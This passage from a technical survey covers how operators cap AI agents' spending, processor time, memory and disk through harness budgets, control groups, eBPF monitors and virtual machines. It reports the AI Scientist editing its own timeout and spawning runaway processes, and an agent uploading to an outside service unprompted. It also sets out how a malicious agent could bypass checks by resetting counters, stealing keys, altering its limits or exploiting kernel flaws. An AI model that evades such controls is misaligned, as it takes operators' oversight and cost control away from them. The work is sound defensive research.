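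This protects the bookkeeping but does not prove that spending will stay under the cap. The compiler can establish that two sub-agents do not spend the same 31 units, but not that 31 units will cover the call. That depends on conditions outside the program: the estimate must be high enough, the provider must respect the limit on output length, its usage figures must be accurate, and its prices must stay the same. Khan also leaves open whether the compiled program keeps every property of the source code.

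A simulation tested what happens when the provider's usage figures are wrong. With accurate figures, none of 1,000 sessions overspent. When the provider reported half of the real cost, 666 sessions overspent. When it reported a fifth of the real cost, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%. The library did not detect the overspending because its own records still balanced. In a matching simulation, comparing those records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average overspend to 23%, but 593 sessions still went over budget.

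The method is also of limited use for now, because none of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust. Most use Python, where the same job requires a lock and careful programming.

### Budgets written as contracts

Ye and Tan approach delegation from another direction, by attaching a formal contract to each agent's task. They write it as

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ).

For the coding agent, *I* could be the bug report, *O* the repaired code in a required format and *S* the set of tools it may use. *R* lists the resource budgets, such as 1 million tokens and 20 dollars, and *T* sets the 60-minute duration. Φ contains the conditions for success, such as all tests passing, and Ψ contains the conditions for ending the task whether or not it has succeeded. A contract starts as a draft, becomes active and then ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated because a limit was reached,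 expired, or terminated from outside.

An agent that delegates work issues smaller contracts to its sub-agents. The formal model has a conservation law requiring all agents' combined use of each resource to stay within the original budget. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and returning anything a sub-agent doesn't use to a common pool.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With contracts, the pair had a limit of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds and regular reports on the remaining budget. Without contracts, it had up to six rounds, no token limit and no budget reports. The pair used an average of 34,606 tokens without contracts and 3,461 with them, a 90% reduction.

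The token cap does not explain that saving. The two groups also differed in their instructions and number of rounds, and average use was well below 50,000 tokens even without a contract. With contracts, use varied so little around 3,461 tokens that the cap can rarely have stopped anything. The pair also solved 37 problems instead of 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13), but an experiment of this size cannot rule out a real loss of a few problems.

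In another experiment, three agents researched, analysed and wrote up 50 topics. Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation law, yet one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens, 40% over, before the monitor halted it. This was possible because the experiment enforced the law when it handed out budgets. Even when the allotments add up to the right total, actual use can still exceed that total if one agent can exceed its share.

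Ye and Tan acknowledge that a contract cannot stop a single expensive call from exceeding the budget, because the harness can count the call's tokens only afterwards. The contract can then block the next call. They say it fully enforces limits on iterations but only approximately enforces limits on spending, where capping output length helps to bound each call. Khan found no overspending when he compared Agent Contracts with his own library at a 2-cent cap, but in that test the program estimated each call's cost beforehand and could refuse the call.

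### The AI Scientist's time limit

All of these checks assume that the agent will not change them. A 2024 incident shows that this assumption can fail. The research company Sakana AI and its university partners had built the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to devise machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and produce a paper. According to Sakana AI, when one experiment hit its timeout, the system tried to edit the code to extend the timeout instead of making the experiment run faster.

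*The AI Scientist* (2024) reports two related cases. In one, the system wrote a script that kept launching itself, and the number of Python processes grew until a person stepped in. In the other, it saved a checkpoint at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. A time limit that the system could not bypass might have cut these runs short, but only a cap on processes in the first case and on disk space in the second would have directly limited the resource being used up.

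The time-limit case is weak evidence of the model's intentions. The timer appears to have been in the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit, and the prompts that Sakana AI released contain no instruction to leave the timer alone. A programmer in a hurry might have made the same change. In the terms used here, this was probably a runaway agent, but the limit would have failed in the same way against a malicious one.

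The 2024 paper describes its own sandboxing as minimal. This fits the events better than a later account of the case, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which describes a controlled sandbox with hardcoded time limits. Sakana AI recommended stronger sandboxing, and later research systems set time limits that the agent could not change. In *CodeScientist* (2025), the container ends each run after 7,200 seconds, whatever the experiment code contains, and keeps the files the experiment has saved. The system in *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) lets the coding agent choose its own timeout up to a fixed maximum.

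### Why a malicious agent can get around these checks

If the agent's code runs in the same process as the harness, it can bypass the limit even when the file that contains the limit is protected. All code in a process shares its memory, and in Python any module can change the variables and functions of another. A single line of agent-written code can therefore reset the recorded spending to zero or replace the checking function with one that always gives permission.

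A separate process removes that shortcut, but if it runs with the same user rights as the harness, it could kill the harness, edit the configuration for the next session, or read the provider's access key and call the model directly. Calls made with a stolen key bypass the counter, so it can't limit them. With Docker Agent, a malicious agent with shell access could also try to start a second session, which would have a fresh budget.

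Rust's compiler checks that the harness's source code follows the ownership rules, but that check does not cover the programs the agent writes later. Khan states that his library is not a defence against an adversary, because any code that can call the function for creating budgets can create another budget. An attacker could also craft prompts that use more of the budget than the estimator predicts.

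The harness receives an ordinary command, such as a request to run the tests, but does not monitor every process that the command starts. Only the kernel can reliably limit those processes. A separate gateway that holds the access keys can refuse paid calls more safely than the harness can.

### What the harness knows about a task

The harness has information that the lower layers lack. The kernel handles both a web search and a software download as network traffic, but the harness has the model's request and can treat the two differently. In their research experiment, Ye and Tan allowed one agent six web searches, a limit that would be hard to express in bytes or core-seconds.

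A check inside the agent's program can also warn before a limit is reached. Ye and Tan propose basing the warning on whichever budget has the highest percentage used. If the coding agent has used 30 of its 60 minutes, 700,000 of its 1 million tokens and $17 of its $20, that figure is 85%, so a rule that warns at 80% would alert the operator or tell the agent to start wrapping up. In Docker Agent, the display turns amber and then red as a budget runs down.

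When an agent reaches a limit, the harness can end the task between two steps and keep the conversation intact. Docker records which limit stopped the run, how much the agent had used and which setting to change, and it marks the run differently from one that finished normally. Killing the agent from outside could leave a half-written file and no explanation. Limits can also help an agent finish a task. In another of Ye and Tan's experiments, with 24 crisis-communication exercises, one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything, while the version with limits completed the same exercise. That is a single case, but retry loops can waste a budget in much the same way.

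These checks take almost no time to run. A budget operation in Khan's library takes less than 200 nanoseconds, while a typical model call takes seconds. He recommends using the checks inside a provider's spending cap, which the agent's code cannot bypass. In the running example, the operator could set the harness to stop at 18 dollars and an outer cap to stop at 20. A runaway agent would then normally end with its work saved and a clear message, and the outer cap would be needed only if the harness failed or the agent got around it.

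## Containers and the limits of a shared kernel

The harness cannot control the processes that a command starts, but the kernel can. On Linux, operators usually limit these processes by running an agent's tools in a container.

### What a container consists of

O'Reilly's *Control Groups* explains that containers run as regular Linux processes. Linux has no single container feature, so software such as Docker creates a container by starting a process and applying three kernel features to it.

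Namespaces restrict what a process can see. One kind of namespace gives the container its own list of processes, so a program inside cannot find the host's other programs or send them a signal to stop. Other kinds give it separate files and network connections. Namespaces do not measure resource use, so a program that can see only itself can still keep every core busy.

Control groups limit how much of the machine's resources a process can use. Google engineers started the work in 2006 and 2007 under the name "Process Containers". According to *Linux Security and Isolation APIs* (Kerrisk, 2023), Linux first included control groups in January 2008, with controls for the processor only. Developers added controls for memory and other resources later.

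*Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's documentation for the current version of control groups, describes a single tree of groups. Every process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in the same group as the process that created it. A limit on a group also applies to all the groups below it, which can tighten the limit but not loosen it. If an agent starts ten sub-agents as processes in its container, they all share the container's two cores. Sub-agents therefore don't each get a fresh budget, at least for the resources the kernel controls.

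System-call filters restrict the requests a process can make to the kernel. Seccomp, a common one, checks each system call against a set of rules and can block the call or kill the process. A coding agent does not need to load new code into the kernel or change the system clock, so the filter can block those calls. Filters do not measure resource use, but they help protect the resource limits by exposing less of the kernel to an attacker.

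### Seven controls

The operator sets limits by writing values into files that the kernel provides for each group. The limits default to "max", which means no limit.

| Control | What it caps | Type | What the kernel does at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cpu.max` | Processor time per period | Rate | Makes the group wait for the next period |
| `memory.high` | Memory held | Level | Slows the group down and reclaims memory |
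| `memory.max` | Memory held | Level | Reclaims memory, then kills a process if that fails |
| `pids.max` | Processes and threads alive | Level | Refuses to create more |
| `io.max` | Disk reads and writes per second | Rate | Delays them |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Nothing by itself | Command | Pauses every process in the group |
| `cgroup.kill` | Nothing by itself | Command | Kills every process in the group |

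`cpu.max` takes an amount of processor time and the length of the period in which it can be used, both in microseconds. The setting `200000 100000` allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, which is as much as two cores can provide, but it doesn't restrict which cores the agent uses. A program that keeps all the cores of an eight-core machine busy uses up its 200 milliseconds of processor time in 25 milliseconds, then waits 75 milliseconds for the next period.

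A group can slightly exceed this cap within one period. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CFS Bandwidth Control*, the kernel distributes the group's allowance to cores in slices, and a core can typically carry up to 1 millisecond of an unused slice into a later period. On eight cores, that adds at most about 8 milliseconds to the 200-millisecond allowance. The group left this extra time unused in an earlier period, so its average use stays within the cap.

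Memory needs different treatment, because a program that holds 4 GB will still hold it in the next period. When a group passes `memory.high`, the kernel slows its processes and tries to reclaim memory, for example by discarding cached copies of files. It never kills a process for passing this limit. Heo intends the limit for groups watched by an outside program that can grant more memory or end the work. At `memory.max`, the kernel also tries to reclaim memory first, but kills a process in the group if it cannot free enough. An optional setting makes it kill the whole group. Heo warns that memory use can temporarily exceed either limit.

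Neither limit counts memory that the kernel has moved to swap space on disk. Swap has its own limit, which also defaults to "max". On a machine with swap space, an agent with a 4 GB `memory.max` can therefore hold more than 4 GB in total unless the operator also limits swap.

`pids.max` protects against programs that keep starting copies of themselves, like the script that the AI Scientist wrote. Once the group reaches the limit, the next attempt to start a process fails with an error, and the existing processes keep running.

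`io.max` limits how fast a group can read from and write to a disk, but not how much space its files take up. One of Heo's examples limits a group to reading 2,097,152 bytes per second. An agent with the same limit on writing could still write 7.5 GB in an hour and a terabyte in five and a half days. To cap disk space, the operator needs a storage quota or a disk of fixed size.

The last two controls stop a group without measuring anything. Freezing a group stops it from using processor time, but it keeps its memory, and the operator can resume it later. Killing a group ends all its processes, including any that are being created. This is more reliable than killing them one at a time from a list, because a program that keeps starting copies of itself could create new ones faster than the list is updated.

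### Applying the controls to the running example

The coding agent's operator can enforce two of the five limits by writing `200000 100000` to `cpu.max` and `4294967296` (in bytes) to `memory.max`. The memory limit is only 36 MB above the highest peak that Zheng and colleagues measured. They recorded memory use once per second, so they could have missed a higher peak.

None of the seven controls can enforce the total of 7,200 core-seconds. Linux has an older limit on the total processor time of a single process, but an agent can start a new process, whose count begins at zero. The operator therefore needs a program outside the container that stops the group when it reaches the total.

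The simplest such program is a timer that writes to `cgroup.kill` after 60 minutes. With the two-core cap in place, the agent can use at most about 7,200 core-seconds in that time. If the kill takes a tenth of a second, the agent can use another 0.2 core-seconds.

The other option is to check how much the group has used so far. The kernel records its accumulated processor time in a file called `cpu.stat`, and the outside program can read this figure every second and kill the group when it reaches 7,200 core-seconds. If stopping it takes *d* seconds, the overshoot can reach about

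2 cores × (1 second + *d*) = 2 + 2*d* core-seconds.

With a delay of 0.1 seconds, this comes to 2.2 core-seconds, or 0.03% of the budget. The operator can allow for it by stopping the agent at 7,197 core-seconds.

At the average processor use that Zheng and colleagues measured with the cloud model, an agent would take about 15 hours to use 7,200 core-seconds. Polling alone would let it run that long, so the operator also needs the timer to enforce the 60-minute limit. With both, the agent stops at whichever limit it reaches first.

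Polling also works much better with `cpu.max`. On a 64-core machine with no rate limit, an agent could use 64 core-seconds between two readings. If the outside program is slow, the rate limit also limits the overrun to two core-seconds for each second of delay. If the program crashes, nothing enforces the total until it restarts.

`cpu.max` limits ordinary processes, but not those under Linux's real-time scheduling, which gives urgent work priority. The CPU time reported in `cpu.stat` includes both. An ordinary user normally cannot switch a process to real-time scheduling, and the operator should not give the agent that right.

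Keeping the harness in a separate group from the tools lets the outside program kill a runaway test suite without stopping the harness. The harness can then save the conversation and report which limit the suite reached.

### Memory that comes in bursts

No single memory limit suits every agent. Across the 144 software tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB. The heaviest task reached its peak only briefly, at 15.4 times its average memory use.

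A server with 128 GB of memory has room for 32 agents if the operator reserves 4 GB for each, but an agent that averages 264 MB leaves more than 90% of that memory idle. A limit of 500 MB per agent makes room for 256 agents, but the kernel will kill any test suite that needs 2 GB.

A cap does not reserve memory, so the operator does not have to set aside the full amount. A hundred agents with 4 GB caps would use about 26 GB in total if they averaged 264 MB each. But if 32 of them reached 4 GB at the same time, they would fill the server, and the kernel might then kill processes in containers that had stayed within their limits.

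Past runs are a poor guide to the right limit. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, with a different solution each time. That comparison covered time on a single task, but across the wider set of tasks, the number of exchanges with the model was also almost no help in predicting peak memory. Memory use depended on the command. With the cloud model, a typical Git command added 13.5 MB, while the heaviest 5% of test runs added at least 518 MB.

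Zheng and colleagues stress how much a kill can set an agent back. In their setup, the harness ran inside the container and kept the conversation in its own memory, so killing the container lost the agent's work. A restarted agent would also have to repeat the container and agent startup, which had already taken 31–48% of the total time. However, the kernel is more likely to kill the test process than the harness, because the test process usually holds most of the memory during a burst. In that case, the harness receives a failed command and can try something else. A kill also does less damage in services that keep the harness outside the sandbox.

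AgentCgroup gives each command its own control group. A small wrapper intercepts the shell command, creates a temporary group below the agent's main group, runs the command there and removes the group afterwards. The operator can then allow a test suite more memory than a file search. If a command bypasses the wrapper, it stays in the main group, so the overall limit still applies.

AgentCgroup enforces its rules with eBPF, which loads small programs into a running kernel after the kernel checks them. When a low-priority command uses too much memory, AgentCgroup delays its requests for more. If that is not enough, it freezes the command, which preserves the agent's state until memory becomes available.

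The agent can also label a command in advance as likely to need a lot of memory or only a little. If the kernel later kills the command or slows it too severely, the wrapper adds an explanation to the error output and suggests a smaller job. A malicious agent could label every command as heavy, but the limit on its main group would still apply.

Zheng and colleagues put the controller in the kernel because programs outside it take tens of milliseconds to react, which they consider too slow. An outside program would often have time to act during a burst of one or two seconds. The delay can still be too long when memory grows at 3 GB per second, the fastest rate they measured. In 50 milliseconds, memory would then grow by 150 MB, more than four times the 36 MB margin in the running example.

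The evaluation of AgentCgroup is preliminary. It replayed memory recordings from three agent runs at 50 times the original speed, treating one as high priority and two as low. Together they needed up to 1,233 MB, but only 1,100 MB was available. Without AgentCgroup, the kernel killed one of the low-priority processes. With it, all three finished, and the high-priority one took 2.8% longer. In a second test with 1,300 MB, AgentCgroup shortened the longest waits for memory in the high-priority process by 29%.

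The first result therefore depends on whether one process survived. The recordings peaked at 406–421 MB, far below the 4 GB bursts that make limits hard to set. The evaluation used no live agent, so it did not test whether agents label their commands accurately or respond sensibly to the explanations. The prototype also needs kernel changes that Linux had not yet adopted.

### Actions hidden inside scripts

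A harness can refuse a tool call to run `git commit`, the command that records changes in a project's history. But the agent might put the command in a script and then ask the harness to run the script. Zheng, Wu and colleagues point out in *ActPlane* (2026) that a check on tool calls misses the commit in this case. The kernel, however, still has to start Git as a separate program.

The ActPlane system uses eBPF to observe operations such as starting a program, opening a file or making a network connection. It can block an operation, kill the process responsible or send the agent a message. It also records earlier events, because many rules depend on them. For example, to enforce "run the tests before committing", it tracks whether the tests have passed since the last change to the source code.

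The main experiment used 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects. For each rule, a language model produced five recorded runs, two that obeyed it and three that broke it. The violations occurred directly in a tool call, in a script, or in a file that appeared harmless. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the 114 violations, while three systems that checked tool calls detected 34–40%. All the systems performed similarly on direct violations, but the three that checked tool calls detected almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files.

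ActPlane missed some violations because some of its rules, which a language model had translated from plain English, were too narrow. After one round of corrections, the detection rate rose to 94.7%. ActPlane also wrongly intervened 18 times in the 76 compliant runs, and 17 of those interventions happened because rules were too broad.

The team designed this benchmark to include indirect violations, so it shows that checks on tool calls can miss these violations, but not how often agents commit them in practice. Language models produced the runs and judged the results, although people reviewed a sample of the judgments.

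The same problem affects budgets. If the harness allows 20 test runs, it counts a script that repeats the tests 500 times as one run. The control group counts the processor time for all 500 toward the agent's limit and can stop the repetitions when they reach it, but it doesn't measure whether they are useful.

A bare refusal from the kernel often doesn't give an agent enough information to choose its next step. When ActPlane detected a violation and explained it, the agent went on to comply in 97.7% of cases, compared with 31.4% without the explanation. Control groups also give little explanation. A program that reaches `pids.max` gets a general error, and one that reaches `memory.max` may be killed. The harness can read the group's event counters and tell the agent which limit it reached, so it doesn't repeat the same command.

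Observing all these operations takes processor time. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to a build of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule was triggered in these measurements, so they don't include the time needed to respond to a violation.

ActPlane can also miss actions that another program carries out for the agent. In a separate test on 361 workplace tasks, unrestrained agents behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. In some of the other 28, the harmful change took place inside another service, such as a database, where ActPlane was not observing the operation. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it.

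### What the limits depend on

Control groups work well against a runaway agent because it has no reason to interfere with them. A retry loop limited to two cores cannot use more by running more often, and a script that keeps launching itself cannot exceed the process limit. Against a malicious agent, the limits are only as reliable as the kernel, the container's configuration and the way the kernel attributes work to each group.

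All parts of the shared kernel run with the same full privileges, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the file system or network code could also change the limits. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the supervisor that Anderson considered too large to test completely. A single machine uses only part of that code, and system-call filters reduce what an agent can reach, but the remainder is still much too large to verify in full.

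In February 2022, Linux developers announced a flaw in control groups that let ordinary users perform an operation reserved for privileged users. Unit 42's *New Linux Vulnerability CVE-2022-0492 Affecting Cgroups* reports that the default protections in most container environments were enough to prevent an escape. Containers were safe if they used seccomp or one of two similar systems, AppArmor and SELinux. The flaw could still expose containers whose operators had switched these protections off.

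The configuration also has to prevent the agent from changing its own limits. If the agent can write to the group's `memory.max` file, it can replace the 4 GB limit with "max", which means no limit. Heo describes a mount option, `nsdelegate`, that makes the kernel reject such changes from inside the container. The agent can still create groups below its own and divide its resources among them.

The operator should also deny the agent access to the service that starts containers. An agent with access can request a new container with no limits. The kernel would still enforce the original group's limits correctly, but the new container's work would not count against them.

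Even with a sound kernel and a careful configuration, the kernel may not charge all work to the right group. Heo describes memory tracking as "not completely water-tight", although it covers all the major uses. When several groups share memory, the kernel charges it to whichever group used it first. If the file system does not support tracking by group, the kernel charges delayed disk writes to the root group, which has no limits. Heo lists ext4, XFS and Btrfs among the file systems that do support it, so the operator can avoid this by choosing one of them.

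Gao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Houdini's Escape*, found that the kernel did some work on behalf of containers without charging it to their control groups. A later paper, *TORPEDO*, by McDonough, Gao and colleagues, presents an automated testing tool that searches for such cases.

Small accounting errors rarely matter with a runaway agent, and the operator can allow for them by leaving some of the machine's capacity free. A malicious agent, however, may have used more than the 7,200 core-seconds recorded for its group. The operator can look for unrecorded use by comparing the machine's total processor use with the sum for all groups. A large unexplained difference would be a warning, but it would not identify the agent responsible if several were running. Giving the agent a separate machine makes the comparison much easier, because there are no other agents to account for.

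## Virtual machines that give each agent its own kernel

A hardware virtual machine comes close to giving each agent a separate computer. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to change the host's limits.

### Popek and Goldberg's condition

In 1974, the computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg worked out what a processor needs to support virtual machines. They called the hypervisor a virtual machine monitor and required three things of it. Programs must behave as they would on the real machine, apart from differences in timing and available resources. Most instructions must run directly on the processor, so that programs lose little speed. The monitor must keep complete control of the machine's resources.

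Complete control means that a program inside the virtual machine can reach only the resources the monitor has allocated to it, and that the monitor can take those resources back. An operator needs the monitor to be able to take them back in order to stop an agent as well as cap its resource use.

Popek and Goldberg's monitor runs the whole guest, including its kernel, in the processor's restricted user mode. This is safe only if certain instructions trap, meaning that the processor saves the program's state and hands control to the monitor. An instruction is *sensitive* if it can change the program's memory allocation or the processor's mode, or if its result depends on the mode or on where the program sits in memory. It is *privileged* if it traps in user mode but not in supervisor mode, which has full rights. Popek and Goldberg proved that if every sensitive instruction is privileged, a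 monitor can meet all three requirements.

In their model, a register holds the start and length of the guest's memory. If the memory starts at address 10,000 and is 4,000 units long, the guest's address 3,999 refers to the real address 13,999, and trying to use address 4,000 causes a trap. If the guest kernel tries to change the length to 8,000, that instruction also traps, and the monitor decides how much memory the guest gets.

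A single sensitive instruction that does not trap can defeat this scheme. The PDP-10, a computer of the time, could not support such a monitor because its instruction for returning to user mode did not trap. Later processor designers often ignored the condition too, which explains the title of Cooperative Computing Lab's *The Virtualization Theorem Ignored for Three Decades*.

Popek and Goldberg's proof does not cover processor time. Their model leaves out interrupts and treats memory as the only resource, so a guest stuck in an endless loop would never trap and the monitor would never regain control. They acknowledged that most practical systems would also have to control the processor.

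### How current machines keep control

Current processors have a separate mode for guests, which Intel calls VT-x. The guest kernel appears to have full privileges in this mode, but certain operations make the processor switch from the guest to the hypervisor. The host's timer also triggers this switch, so the hypervisor regains control even if the guest does nothing but loop.

A kernel protects memory with page tables, which translate the addresses in a program into locations in memory. In a virtual machine, the guest's page tables lead only to guest-physical addresses, which the processor then looks up in a second set of tables that the hypervisor controls. The guest kernel can put any address in its own tables, but if that address has no entry in the second set, the processor returns control to the hypervisor.

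The guest also needs a disk and a network connection, and the hypervisor usually provides simulated ones. A driver in the guest writes a request into shared memory and signals the host. Software on the host then checks the request and performs the real operation.

On Linux, KVM, a part of the host kernel, manages the guest's processor and memory, and an ordinary process simulates the devices. The name "virtual machine monitor" now often refers to this process alone. Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote a monitor called Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on shared machines. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) explain in *Firecracker* that they wanted the isolation of a virtual machine without the usual overhead.

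Firecracker simulates only disks, network cards, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, while QEMU, an older general-purpose monitor, supports more than 40 devices. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code and QEMU has more than 1.4 million, so an attacker inside a Firecracker guest has much less code in which to look for a flaw.

### Memory and processor time

The operator applies the running example's memory limit by giving the virtual machine 4 GB when it starts. The host also needs memory for the monitor, less than 5 MB per Firecracker guest according to Agache and colleagues, and for work such as handling network traffic. A server with 128 GB cannot hold 32 guests that all use their full 4 GB, because nothing would remain for the host.

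The agent cannot use the full 4 GB, because the guest kernel needs some of it. A test suite with the 4,060 MB peak that Zheng and colleagues measured would probably not fit. If the guest runs out of memory, its kernel can kill one of its processes without affecting other agents. A script that keeps launching copies of itself can fill the guest's memory and process table, but not the host's.

Many hosts supply memory only when the guest first uses it, which lets them allocate more than they physically have. Reclaiming that memory is harder, because although a cooperative guest can return what it no longer needs, a malicious one can keep it. The host could move some of the guest's memory to disk (swap), but Agache and colleagues advise against this because it can help attackers extract information. Without swap, the host's remaining option is to terminate the guest.

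The number of virtual cores limits how much processor time the agent's code can use, because each virtual core is a thread on the host and a thread can use only one real core at a time. According to *Firecracker internals*, a Firecracker process has one thread for each virtual core, one that handles devices and one that receives commands from the host. With two virtual cores, the agent's own code can therefore never use more than two real cores at once.

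The agent can cause more than 7,200 core-seconds of work in an hour, even though it has only two virtual cores. If its programs keep both cores busy and also send a constant stream of disk requests, the device thread could occupy a third core. In the worst case, the three threads would use 3 × 3,600 = 10,800 core-seconds in an hour. The operator can prevent this by putting the whole Firecracker process in a control group with a two-core limit.

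A virtual machine has a whole number of virtual cores, so a limit such as half a core also requires a control group. The *compute resources* documentation for BoxLite, a sandbox tool, warns that a self-hosted Linux machine may start a sandbox without the requested limit if it cannot configure the control group. The machine logs an error but still runs the agent. The core count inside the sandbox would not reveal the problem, because it does not reflect the limit on processor time. An operator who needs a hard cap should make the launch fail if any limit is missing.

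The host can check an agent's use against the total of 7,200 core-seconds by polling the group's processor time, as it would for a container. The accounting is more reliable than for a container because the guest kernel's work runs on the virtual cores' threads, so the host counts it toward the right agent. The host kernel still does some work for the guest's disk and network traffic, and may not count all of it. Agache and colleagues give this as a reason for limiting traffic in the monitor, adding that they "do not trust the guest to implement its own limits".

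### Disk and network traffic

Firecracker limits traffic with a token bucket. The tokens are permissions to transfer data, unrelated to a language model's tokens. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at *r* tokens per second. If each token allows one byte, a guest needs 1,000 tokens to send 1,000 bytes and has to wait if the bucket has too few.

The guest can start with at most *b* tokens and receives at most *r* × *T* more during a time *T*, so

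total traffic over time *T* ≤ *b* + *r* × *T*.

With a bucket of 500 MB and a rate of 5 MB per second, an agent can download a 500 MB package as fast as the connection allows. After that, it has to slow down to 5 MB per second. In one hour it can receive at most

500 MB + 5 MB/s × 3,600 s = 18,500 MB.

After a day, the ceiling is 432,500 MB. A token bucket is therefore a rate limit with an allowance for bursts.

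Firecracker applies these limits to each device, with separate limits for sending and receiving. If both directions use the settings above, total network traffic could reach 37,000 MB in an hour. An operator can also add to that total by allowing a one-time burst to speed up booting. A second bucket can count operations instead of bytes, because many tiny requests could keep the host busy while moving little data.

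Disk space is simpler to limit, because Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk of fixed size instead of access to the host's file system. On a 20 GB virtual disk, the checkpoints from the AI Scientist's faulty program would have run out of space long before they reached a terabyte. Agache and colleagues chose this design for security, because file systems are large and complex and the guest does not need access to the host's.

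### Control groups around a virtual machine

An operator can combine a virtual machine with the resource limits used for containers. A Firecracker guest runs as a process on the host, so administrators can see it in the process list, kill it, and apply the same control groups they would use for a container. An agent with full rights inside the guest can change any control groups set up there, but not the host's.

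AWS relies on this combination. Agache and colleagues describe control groups as much more flexible than Firecracker's own limits, and they added features to Firecracker only where they had a compelling reason. They left processor scheduling and memory management to Linux. But installing Firecracker does not automatically give an operator suitable limits. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* notes that it comes without any particular control-group rules.

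Firecracker also includes the jailer, a program that confines the monitor process before the guest starts. The jailer restricts the process to a few files, gives it separate process and network namespaces, removes its special privileges and filters its system calls. Containers are isolated with largely the same techniques. The filter permits only 24 system calls and 30 device commands. An attacker in the guest who exploits a flaw in Firecracker and takes over the monitor process still has to escape from the jail.

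### gVisor and Kata Containers

gVisor takes a position between an ordinary container and a virtual machine. Its central component is the Sentry, a program that implements much of what a Linux kernel does but runs as a normal process. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* contrasts the Sentry, which answers many system calls itself, with Firecracker, which runs a complete guest operating system. When an agent's program opens a file or starts another program, it makes the request to the Sentry. The Sentry then asks the host kernel for help only where necessary, and it uses a smaller range of the kernel's functions than ordinary programs do.

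In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in separate gVisor sandboxes. Some programs ran as root, the Linux user with full rights, but this did not give them full rights on the host. One sandbox ran Docker so an agent could start its own containers inside it.

Their commands set no processor or memory limits, however, so a faulty agent could have used most of the machine's processor time or memory without escaping from its sandbox. The network was also open. When one agent could not display a screenshot in its chat window, it uploaded the picture to a public image service on its own initiative and replied with a link. The upload was harmless, but it shows that an agent may use outside services without being told to. To limit what agents in gVisor use, the operator needs the host's control groups for local resources and separate controls on the network.

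Kata Containers looks like a container system to the operator but starts a small virtual machine for each container or group of related containers. Unlike gVisor, it runs a real Linux kernel in each one. It can use existing virtual machine monitors, including QEMU, so its security depends partly on which one the operator chooses.

| Sandbox | What answers the agent's system calls | What has to remain secure on the host |
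|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel | Host kernel |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry and the kernel functions it uses |
| Firecracker | Guest's Linux kernel | KVM, Firecracker and the kernel functions they use |
| Kata Containers | Guest's Linux kernel | The hypervisor, the chosen monitor and the kernel functions they use |

All four also depend on the processor and on whoever configures the host. Firecracker and KVM together have about 170,000 lines of code, far fewer than Linux but still hard to verify completely. Agache and colleagues accept also relying on Linux because a good scheduler can take decades to develop. They cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and in their experience a monitor mostly uses that code.

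### Coding agents on a developer's computer

Many people run coding agents without any of this protection. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey in which 68 of 80 respondents used coding agents, but only 26 of those 68 currently used a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never used one, 21 had never considered it. Many respondents came from technical and security circles, so Prasakis suspects that sandboxes are even less common among other users.

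SideKernel is meant to make a microVM on a Mac almost as convenient as an ordinary terminal. One command starts a new guest with the current folder attached and Claude Code already installed. It is designed for a hostile agent with full rights inside the guest. The credentials for the model stay on the host, where a small proxy adds them to the agent's requests. SideKernel has had no formal security review.

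Prasakis compared SideKernel, which isolates the agent in a microVM, with four other sandboxes in 23 tests of file sharing, networking and setup. None of the tests covered limits on processor time, memory or spending, and the paper doesn't describe any such limits in SideKernel.

The agent can also write directly to the attached folder, and those files take up space on the Mac's disk regardless of the virtual disk's size. The folder therefore needs its own storage quota.

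Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) describes a similar approach in Docker Sandboxes, which gives each agent session its own microVM with a private copy of Docker inside, so that the agent can build and run containers. Because Firecracker runs only on Linux, Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, which also works on macOS and Windows. File access, network rules and credentials are set from outside the microVM before the agent starts.

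The operator can enforce two limits from the running example by creating a sandbox with `--cpus 2 --memory 4g`. Without these flags, according to Docker's *sbx create*, a local sandbox gets all of the computer's cores (up to 16 on one type of Linux machine) and half of its memory, up to 32 GB. On a 16-core laptop, an agent could then use 16 × 3,600 = 57,600 core-seconds in an hour, eight times the running example's total. Local sandboxes also have no expiry setting, so the operator has to provide the timer.

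The cloud version starts with 2 cores and 4 GB, and Docker's *Use cloud sandboxes* gives a default lifetime of one hour. These values match the running example, so the ceiling is again 7,200 core-seconds. But the operator can tell the service to restart the sandbox when its time is up, and total CPU use then continues to grow.

Docker's *Architecture* describes two routes by which an agent can affect the host, although Docker advertises "no path back to the host". A directly attached folder exposes the host's real files. As with Codex, some tools that the operator connects through the Model Context Protocol also run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's two-core limit does not cover them. Both routes pass through Docker's controls, so they are not necessarily escapes, but the operator has to budget for them separately.

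### Agents on Kubernetes

Companies that run many agents on a cluster of machines often use Kubernetes, a system that starts containers and distributes them among the machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox project for code that a model has written. With Agent Sandbox, an operator can describe a sandbox in a configuration file, choose gVisor or Kata Containers for each one, and keep a pool of prepared sandboxes to reduce the wait.

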